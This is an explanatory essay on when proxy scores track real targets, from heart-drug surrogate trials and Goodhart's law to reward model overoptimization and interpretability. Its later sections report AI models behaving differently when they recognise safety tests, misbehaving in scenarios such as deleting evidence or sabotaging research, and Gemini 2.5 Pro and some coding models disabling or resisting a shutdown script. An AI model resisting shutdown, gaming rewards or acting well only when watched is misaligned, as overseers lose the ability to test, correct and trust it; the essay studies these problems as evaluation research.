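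## Under what conditions does a proxy score remain a good guide?

A proxy score remains a good guide as long as the changes that raise it also improve the target. A high correlation between the two does not guarantee this, because a change can raise the score through a mechanism that does not involve the target. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, partly because relying on some proxies led to patients' deaths.

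### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected drugs that suppress these beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s. Its researchers first checked that a drug could suppress a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to a drug or a placebo. They stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying.

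Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the total deaths after an average of ten months, and the abstract in Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* gives the causes:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

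About 8.3% of patients on a drug died, compared with 3.5% on placebo. The researchers could not explain the extra deaths. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting and further heart attacks, were about equally common in both groups, so tracking them would not have revealed the danger either.

In the "surrogate paradox", a treatment improves a proxy that is associated with the outcome that matters, but makes that outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses heart rhythm drugs as its example.

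### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers call a proxy that replaces the outcome of interest a surrogate outcome. The statistician R. L. Prentice proposed the first formal test for surrogates in 1989, and Weir and Taylor (2022) describe it in *Informed decision‐making*, a review of later methods. Prentice defined a surrogate as valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

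Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. In simplified form, the two central conditions are

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) ≠ P(T).

The first line is what people usually mean by Prentice's criterion. Under this criterion, if a doctor already knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't improve the prediction of the outcome. The second line requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome. If the criterion had held for heart rhythm, two patients with the same rhythm would have had the same risk of death, even if a drug had produced that rhythm in only one of them.

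*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this test a very high and probably unrealistic standard, because the surrogate has to account for the treatment's whole effect. A single side effect that shortens life is enough to make a surrogate fail.

### Why correlation is not enough

A surrogate score can correlate perfectly with an outcome and still mislead about whether a treatment helps. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows this with a graph of two straight lines, one for each group in a trial. Suppose every untreated patient's risk of disease, in percent, equals their surrogate score, while every treated patient's risk is twice their score. The correlation within each group is then exactly 1. If the treatment lowers the average score from 10 to 7, the average risk still rises from 10% to 14%.

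A proxy can mislead when it lumps together things that affect the outcome and things that don't. For example, only some bowel polyps can turn into cancer. Suppose that 30 in every 100 people have only harmless polyps and another 10 have dangerous ones. A drug that clears the harmless polyps from 20 people halves the share of people with polyps, from 40% to 20%, without preventing any cancer. Debiasing methods that lower a word-vector bias score but leave stereotyped words close together fail in much the same way.

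In a trial of the drug finasteride, fewer men developed prostate cancer on the drug than on placebo, but a larger share of the cancers in the finasteride group were high-grade, the kind more likely to kill.

A surrogate can also work for one treatment and fail for another. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks and deaths. Hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, and many doctors expected it to protect women's hearts, but a randomised trial found that it increased heart disease. The therapy presumably causes harm in another way, such as by making the blood more likely to clot.

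### Checking a surrogate across many trials

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the final outcome, which data on individual patients can answer. The second is whether treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the final outcome, which requires many randomised trials to answer. For each trial, statisticians estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the final outcome. They then calculate R², the share of the variation in effects on the final outcome that the effects on the surrogate explain.

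| Surrogate | Final outcome | Trials | Patients | R² across trials (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tumour left after drug treatment, breast cancer | Survival without relapse or similar events | 12 | 11,955 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| Survival without disease, HER2-positive breast cancer | Survival | 8 | 21,480 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Survival without progression, advanced colorectal cancer, older trials | Survival | 10 | 1,744 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
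| The same, newer analysis | Survival | 22 | 16,762 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

In the first row, patients whose tumours disappeared had less than half the rate of relapse and similar events of those whose tumours did not. But a treatment's effect on how many tumours disappeared gave almost no information about its effect on relapse. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures whatever treatment they receive, which creates a correlation across patients but not across treatments. Doctors may also treat patients more aggressively when a tumour remains, which can cancel out the advantage of a drug that clears more tumours.

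The colorectal figures show that a surrogate can stop working. In the older trials, doctors had only one family of drugs to offer once the cancer had progressed. As more treatments became available, the time before progression became a weaker predictor of how long a patient would live.

Weir and Taylor report that the German agency IQWiG counts a surrogate as highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% interval for R² is at least 0.72. The older colorectal result, at 0.88, would have passed. The newer one is far below the threshold, so even a surrogate that passes a strict statistical test can become unreliable when doctors change how they treat the disease.

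Regulators often accept much weaker evidence. Weir and Taylor cite a survey of 194 US cancer drug approvals that relied on surrogates, in which 61% had no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality, and only 5% had a consistently high one. Another study found that trials with surrogate outcomes reported treatment effects 28 to 48% larger than trials with outcomes that matter directly to patients.

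Blood pressure is one of the better surrogates. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite a meta-analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in blood pressure were associated with proportionally larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. They still call for more evidence before applying this result to renal denervation, which lowers blood pressure with a procedure instead of a drug.

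A change in how developers build a component of an AI system is the counterpart of a medical treatment. Chiu and colleagues compared nine sets of word vectors that differed only in window size, so by this standard they tested nine doses of a single treatment.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

Even an imperfect proxy can help a developer who scores several candidates and keeps the best one. Suppose that proxy scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution (the two-dimensional version of a bell curve) with correlation ρ, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A candidate with proxy score *s* then has an expected true quality of ρ × *s*. If *mₙ* is the expected highest proxy score among *n* candidates, the expected gain over a random choice is

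gain = ρ × *mₙ*.

For ten candidates, *mₙ* is about 1.54, so a proxy with ρ = 0.5 gains 0.77 standard deviations of true quality.

| Candidates | Expected highest proxy score | Gain if ρ = 0.5 | Gain if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.59 |

Choosing among ten candidates with the better proxy gives almost the same gain as choosing among a hundred with the worse one. If candidates are hard to produce, it may therefore be easier to improve the proxy than to produce more of them. The winner's score also exaggerates its quality, because the highest score partly reflects luck. With ρ = 0.5, the winner's quality is on average only half as many standard deviations above the mean as its score.

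### Comparing similar candidates

A correlation usually falls when the candidates are more alike. In the same model, true quality is the sum of a part that the proxy predicts, with variance ρ², and a part that it misses, with variance 1 − ρ². If the spread of proxy scores shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was, the predictable part shrinks with it, but the other part stays the same. The new correlation is

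ρ′ = ρ*u* / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²).

If a proxy's correlation with quality is ρ = 0.8, it explains 0.64 of the variance in quality and leaves 0.36 unexplained. If the standard deviation of the proxy scores then shrinks to a quarter, the explained variance falls to 0.64/16, or 0.04, while the unexplained variance stays at 0.36. The proxy now explains a tenth of the total variance, so its correlation with quality drops to √0.1, or about 0.32.

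Within the narrower group, an extra point of proxy score still predicts as much extra quality as before, but the candidates differ by fewer points. If their scores are still roughly normal, choosing the best of ten improves quality by only 0.31 of the original standard deviations instead of 1.23. A similar effect probably helped reduce the agreement between benchmark measures when Chanin compared similar sparse autoencoders.

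The formula also works in reverse. A correlation of 0.32 among a few leading systems is compatible with a correlation of 0.8 across all systems, so a developer should not discard a proxy just because it ranks the leading systems poorly.

### Chains of proxies

Developers often have evidence for each step of a chain but not for the whole. They might know that a quiz score correlates with a tagger's accuracy, and that the tagger's accuracy correlates with the quality of a search tool. *When is correlation transitive* proves how little this can guarantee. If the two correlations are *a* and *b*, then, as *When is correlation transitive* shows, the correlation from one end to the other lies between

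*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If the quiz and the tagger have a correlation of 0.7, and so do the tagger and the search tool, the correlation between the quiz and the search tool can be anywhere from 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02 to 0.49 + 0.51 = 1. Quiz scores could therefore be slightly negatively correlated with the quality of the search tool, because two measures with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variance. The tagger might share one half with the quiz, through knowledge of common words, and a different half with the search tool, through the ability to recognise rare company names.

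The same result follows from geometry if we treat each measure as an arrow and each correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A correlation of 0.7 is an angle of about 45.6 degrees. Two such angles can add up to 91.1 degrees, just past a right angle, so two measures that each correlate at 0.7 with a third can have a slightly negative correlation with each other.

The worst case is unlikely. If the parts that the links leave unexplained are uncorrelated, the end-to-end correlation is the product *ab*, or 0.49 here. A third link of 0.7 would reduce it to 0.34. Two links of 0.9 are much safer because they guarantee an end-to-end correlation of at least 0.62. Finding the actual value requires measuring the first and last measures in the chain on the same systems.

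### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

These calculations describe a fixed relationship between proxy and target, but using a proxy can change it. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise:

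| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is only partly correlated with the goal, so the highest score also reflects other things | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | The relationship changes at extreme scores | Longer answers are more helpful, until they become too long to read |
| Causal | Changing the proxy does not change the goal | Clearing harmless polyps to prevent cancer |
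| Adversarial | Someone games the proxy | A company changes its training to look better on a regulator's measure |

The regressional kind exaggerates the winner's quality, as the selection table shows, but under the normal model a higher score still means higher expected quality. A developer can correct for the exaggeration by multiplying the winner's score by ρ. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because tests on ordinary examples may show no sign of it.

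Suppose that a reward model scores answers perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 is gibberish that happens to get a score of 10. Gibberish has a true quality of 0, the same as the average answer, and the true quality of all other answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is about 0.95. Here is what happens when a developer picks the highest-scoring answer:

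| Answers to choose from | Chance that one or more is gibberish | Average score of the pick | Average true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.51 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

The score keeps climbing as quality first improves and then collapses. A developer who checked the reward model on 100 random answers would have a 90% chance of seeing no gibberish and concluding that the model was perfect.

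### Reward that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of reversal in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

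The gold score at first rose along with the proxy score, then levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed the curve

R = *d*(α − β*d*).

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write. For best-of-N, the divergence equals log N − (N − 1)/N. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly its curve bends down. Both constants depend on the reward model.

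The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak would be at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data on choices among up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, R = *d*(α − β log *d*), and moved the language model much further from its starting point for the same improvement.

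Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores and a smaller decline. A penalty for moving too far from the original model, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, had about the same effect as stopping earlier. It did not raise the gold score achievable at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score provably could not fall as the proxy score rose. A fall in the gold score therefore requires a different kind of noise or another form of Goodhart's law.

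Later theory shows that a proxy's reliability depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also treats the proxy as the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law has a weak effect. When very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores, so selecting more strongly on the proxy makes the result worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal, which matters in practice because a reward model's errors are unlikely to be independent of the quality of the answer.

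The gold model was itself a proxy for human judgement, and the constants it produced come from 2022 models. But the general shape is still a reason to keep checking the target during optimisation. A test before training covers only the answers the model writes at that point.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety test uses a model's behaviour in invented situations as a proxy for its behaviour in real ones. If the model recognises that a situation is invented, its score may reflect that recognition as well as its ordinary tendencies.

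Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to measure this. One test had 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence against the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but more than 80% of the time its output included a remark that the situation looked like a test. The researchers then identified directions in the model's activations that represented ideas such as "this is a test" or "this content is fake", and steered the model away from them.

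Steering away from any of these directions made the model mention testing less often. For some directions, it also began to misbehave, in at most 8 to 9% of scenarios. For most of the others, the misbehavior rate was 1 to 5% or zero. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random latents at the same strength, and the model never misbehaved, so the effect did not come simply from disturbing the activations.

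The 8% figure probably overstates the model's true rate of misbehaviour because it is the highest result among several directions. The steering may also have weakened the model's reasoning, or the directions may have mixed recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, though Anthropic thought the second explanation less likely. The original rate of zero is also uncertain, since 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%.

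The effect varied between tests:

| Test | Mentioned testing | Misbehaved, no steering | Misbehaved, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also genuinely improved on Claude Sonnet 4. The second conclusion is plausible for research sabotage, where the gap remained large after steering, but less secure for the temptation scenarios, where 8 or 9% is close to 11%. Anthropic also points out that the model need not have been deceiving anyone, because noticing a test might remind it of its principles.

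Steering is only a partial remedy, and sometimes a developer has to abandon a test. Anthropic withheld the full results of three families of scenarios from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. The model had recognised the scenarios so often that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in real situations. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

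### Conditions to check

Before relying on a proxy score, a developer can check whether these conditions hold:

- Several different kinds of change have raised the score, and those that raised it more also improved the target more.
- The new candidates, and the setting in which people will use them, resemble the ones in those experiments.
- The candidates' scores differ by more than the noise between repeated runs, and by enough to predict a difference in the target that matters.
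- If the evidence comes from a chain of proxies, someone has measured the score and the final target on the same systems.
- The highest-scoring candidates also do well on the target, including candidates produced late in optimisation.
- People who tried to raise the score without improving the target did not succeed.
- When the component is a model that could recognise the test, making the test more realistic or suppressing the recognition leaves the result about the same.

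## What can intrinsic tests show that task results cannot?

Intrinsic tests can show which part of a system is at fault and whether an explanation of a model is true. A task result alone shows neither, because it also depends on the rest of the system, which can hide a component's faults if it is strong or make a good component look bad if it is weak.

### Looking inside an agent's memory

AI agents that work on long projects keep notes in an external store, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Developers usually test this memory by asking the agent questions. In *Beyond Downstream QA*, Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026) also inspected the store itself.

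Toma and colleagues wrote 30 sequences of facts that change over time and had language models turn them into emails, meeting notes and other documents. In one sequence, a company keeps a three-terabyte database on its own servers, considers two cloud services, chooses one and starts to move. Each document gives only the new information, so the memory has to retain the rest. Because they started from the facts, Toma and colleagues knew what the memory should contain after every document.

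Memory accuracy is the share of these facts that the store contains, with half credit for a partial match. Task accuracy is the share of questions that a language model answers correctly after searching the store, with half credit for a partly right answer. Across the 30 sequences, the share of missed facts correlated at −0.84 with memory accuracy but only −0.39 with task accuracy. Toma and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation to the language model's ability to make up for gaps, for example by piecing together an answer from fragments.

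These two correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Missed facts and memory accuracy are nearly the same measurement, so a correlation like −0.84 was to be expected. On 16 of the 30 sequences, the answers scored exactly 50% in all 11 runs, which limits how strongly that score can correlate with any other measure. Making up for gaps also seems to have been a less common problem than the search not finding stored facts or the language model not using them. Task accuracy was at least five points above memory accuracy on only three sequences, and at least five points below it on 18.

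The results by difficulty make a better case for looking inside:

| Difficulty | Task accuracy, % | Memory accuracy, % | Facts missed, % | Correct memory operation, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated almost word for word | 50.9 | 68.0 | 54.4 | 33.8 |
| Facts embedded in longer text | 47.7 | 67.0 | 61.1 | 16.5 |
| Facts that require inference | 47.7 | 46.7 | 86.3 | 10.1 |

(Partial matches seem to count as missed, which is why memory accuracy and missed facts add up to more than 100%.)

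A developer who saw only task accuracy would think that harder documents made almost no difference. For each new piece of information, the system has to decide whether to create, update, confirm or replace a fact, and the last column shows that it chose correctly only a tenth of the time on the hardest documents. It also filled the store with fragments, averaging 22.4 facts per sequence on the hardest documents and 9.6 on the easiest.

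Toma and colleagues want both kinds of evaluation. They compare them to unit tests, which check one component of a program, and end-to-end tests, which check the whole program. An agent that answers well from a bad memory depends on its language model to compensate, and it may fail when the questions get harder. If the memory is good but the answers are bad, the developer should look at the search or at the model that writes the answers.

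### True to the model, or only useful

An explanation can be false even when the task result is good. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it.

They describe an imaginary tool that highlights the words behind a model's answer. The tool highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 questions right. A user accepts the 80 answers with sensible-looking highlights, works out the other 20 alone and gets half of them right. The user scores 90, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

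Nobody could build this tool exactly as described, because it would require a way to tell when the model is right. But a real tool could accidentally have a weaker version of the same effect if its explanations looked tidier when the model was more likely to be right.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that users' performance cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. That may not matter to a trivia player who only wants better answers, but it matters a great deal to a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation cites earlier convictions but the model relied on the defendant's address, the judge may accept a prediction that the law would not allow.

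Asking people whether an explanation looks right doesn't help either, because people who need the explanation don't know how the model reasoned. A test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with the model, for example by deleting the supposedly important words and checking whether the model's output changes. But an explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

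Later work keeps the distinction. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) requires a method both to reflect the system's internal logic and to be relevant to the task and the people involved. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

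Researchers disagree about how much weight to give tests of understanding. In December 2025, after its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind proposed a different approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team argued that a project should start from a "North Star", a goal that would help make very powerful AI safe. Since that goal usually concerns future models, researchers also need a proxy task they can test now. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model.

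The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would make researchers more confident that they had made progress towards the goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda justifies this approach by arguing that an objective task helps to show whether an insight is true, and that the link to a larger goal makes the insight more likely to be useful.

The team also advises trying the simplest methods first. In one of its investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they stopped there without examining its activations. (Other researchers later found that some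 of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not carry over to them.)

Stephen Casper argued for benchmarks in 2023 because researchers often judged explanations by intuition. If a neuron is active on pictures of dogs, "this neuron detects dogs" is a hypothesis, and it needs a test such as removing the neuron and checking for the predicted effect. Even a numerical test may be of little use if it only measures what the tool was trained to optimise.

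Casper and colleagues built a benchmark in which people used nine tools to identify triggers hidden in an image classifier. Some tools were nearly useless, and even with the better ones, people identified the right trigger less than half the time on average, which a few attractive examples would not have shown.

### Objections to proxy tasks

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that pragmatic interpretability judges a study both by whether we learned something about the model and by whether a chosen measurement improved, and that these standards conflict. Studying a model's internals is slow, but the results are compared with those of methods like prompting that ignore the internals. The research that continues will then be whatever outperformed those methods, whether or not it explained anything.

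The essay's example is the natural-language autoencoder. Anthropic, which developed it, warns that it could describe structure the activations don't contain. It might therefore help with a task and still be wrong about the model, like the tool with random highlights.

Google DeepMind's proposal answers much of this objection in principle. A proxy task can test understanding, for example through an auditing game or by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The team considers comparison with simpler methods crucial when a project contributes a new method. When a project contributes an insight, the team mainly wants researchers to make a non-trivial prediction and test it. In practice, though, a higher score is easier to recognise and reward than a better explanation, so the critic's worry about incentives remains.

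A proxy task can also stop tracking the goal without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Goodhart's law applies, citing a lie detector that only catches explicit statements like "I should lie now". The detector would do well on a benchmark full of such statements but fail on a model that deceives more carefully. The team recommends regularly looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, testing on different data and changing the task when necessary. But it gives no rule for deciding when a task has stopped working, and the most important failures may involve behaviour that no current model shows.

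If an intrinsic test showed that the lie detector responded to the word "lie", researchers could predict that it would fail on a careful liar before trying it on one. They could not predict this from the benchmark score alone.

### The case for understanding first

A third objection is that important discoveries rarely start from a planned use. In the online discussion of the proposal, one commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs and thinks part of the field should do it, but suspects too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it. It recommends exploring freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for an objective test of the result.

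The proposal's leading example, Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, gives the objection some support. The work began with curiosity about what would happen. Jack Lindsey, who led it, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. Google DeepMind attributes his team's success partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

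In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the older aim of fully understanding neural networks. Gao compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and can reveal mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know about. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models. If researchers know why a method works, Gao thinks it is more likely to keep working, or at least to show signs of trouble before it fails.

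Gao agrees that research needs measurable feedback, but thinks intrinsic tests can supply it. One test replaces a feature's real activity with the activity that its explanation predicts, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Another checks whether a circuit, a small set of connected parts thought to produce a behaviour, is both necessary and sufficient for it. These tests are much harder to pass than checking whether an explanation sounds sensible.

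Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. A test that every method fails can't rank them, but it shows how far the field is from its goal. Methods have improved substantially on the weaker tests. A circuit published in 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison is not quite fair, because the team trained new models to be easier to interpret, while the earlier circuit came from an ordinary model.

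A commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because a capable AI contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. If ambitious work aims only to be more reliable than other methods, the commenter didn't see how it differed from the pragmatic approach. The commenter still wanted some researchers to pursue it, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

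The disagreement is therefore largely about how to divide effort. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both sides, argues that each is right about something important but also misses something. It agrees with the pragmatic side that research has to be grounded in real behaviour and data.

### When an explanation can serve as an evaluation

If researchers could trust explanations of a model, they could use them to evaluate it. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for trusting an explanation. A claim about the model must be falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning that it holds up in repeated runs and on new kinds of input. And it must be predictive, meaning that researchers can use it to say how the model will behave in cases they haven't tried.

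Their main example is a program that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender here and the English gives none, so the translation is acceptable. The output can't show whether the program used the masculine as a default or because it associates doctors with men.

Suppose researchers find a neuron that makes the program choose "el". If all the doctors in a simplified set of training data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Both explanations fit every training example but predict different results on new sentences. If the neuron is active for a female doctor and inactive for a male teacher, it represents the profession, and the program is probably biased. If the pattern is reversed, the neuron represents gender. Once researchers know which explanation is right,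 they can use the neuron to check for bias in a single translation, even one that looks correct.

Lee and colleagues judge that no common family of methods yet meets all three conditions:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Models that predict through concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
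| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These are broad judgements, and the "yes" for probes seems generous because deception detectors missed whole kinds of lies when tested on new data. Still, the table is a reason to be cautious about replacing behavioural tests with explanations.

### When nobody can observe the target

Hidden misalignment in a future model is the hardest thing to test a tool on, because nobody can collect a hundred future models, some safe and some not, and count how many the tool classifies correctly. Researchers therefore can't measure how well any current score predicts whether a tool will detect hidden misalignment.

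Researchers can still make their tests resemble the future problem. They can implant behaviours in test models, so that they know the right answers in advance, and current models sometimes show related behaviour without any implanting. Google DeepMind also suggests that researchers work under limits they may face later. For example, to imitate studying an AI whose outputs are too advanced for people to understand, researchers could avoid reading a current model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model.

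When the available proxies are very poor, Google DeepMind usually prefers to wait. For example, it prefers to wait before working on detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, because nobody knows what those models will look like. Waiting avoids wasted work, but the models may arrive before anyone has a method. This risk is more pressing because AISI found that models can already solve much harder problems without written reasoning.

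In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely for now on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects those behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. Although he defends interpretability, he says that it has not yet come close to making AI safer, and that most gains so far seem to have come from behavioural testing, changes to training and good software design.

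Evaluations of AI agents that do interpretability research also lack an answer key. A common test is whether an agent can reproduce the findings of human experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that the experts' explanation may be incomplete, and that the agent may remember the published answer or make a good guess. The paper proposes an intrinsic test based on whether parts of the model are functionally interchangeable, which doesn't require a human explanation.

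Researchers could also test how well their proxies carry over from one generation of models to the next. Before a new model appears, they would record a ranking of their tools based on current models, then compare it with how useful the tools proved on the new model. Several rounds of this would show how quickly a proxy task goes out of date, though a model much better at hiding its aims than its predecessors could still depart from the pattern.
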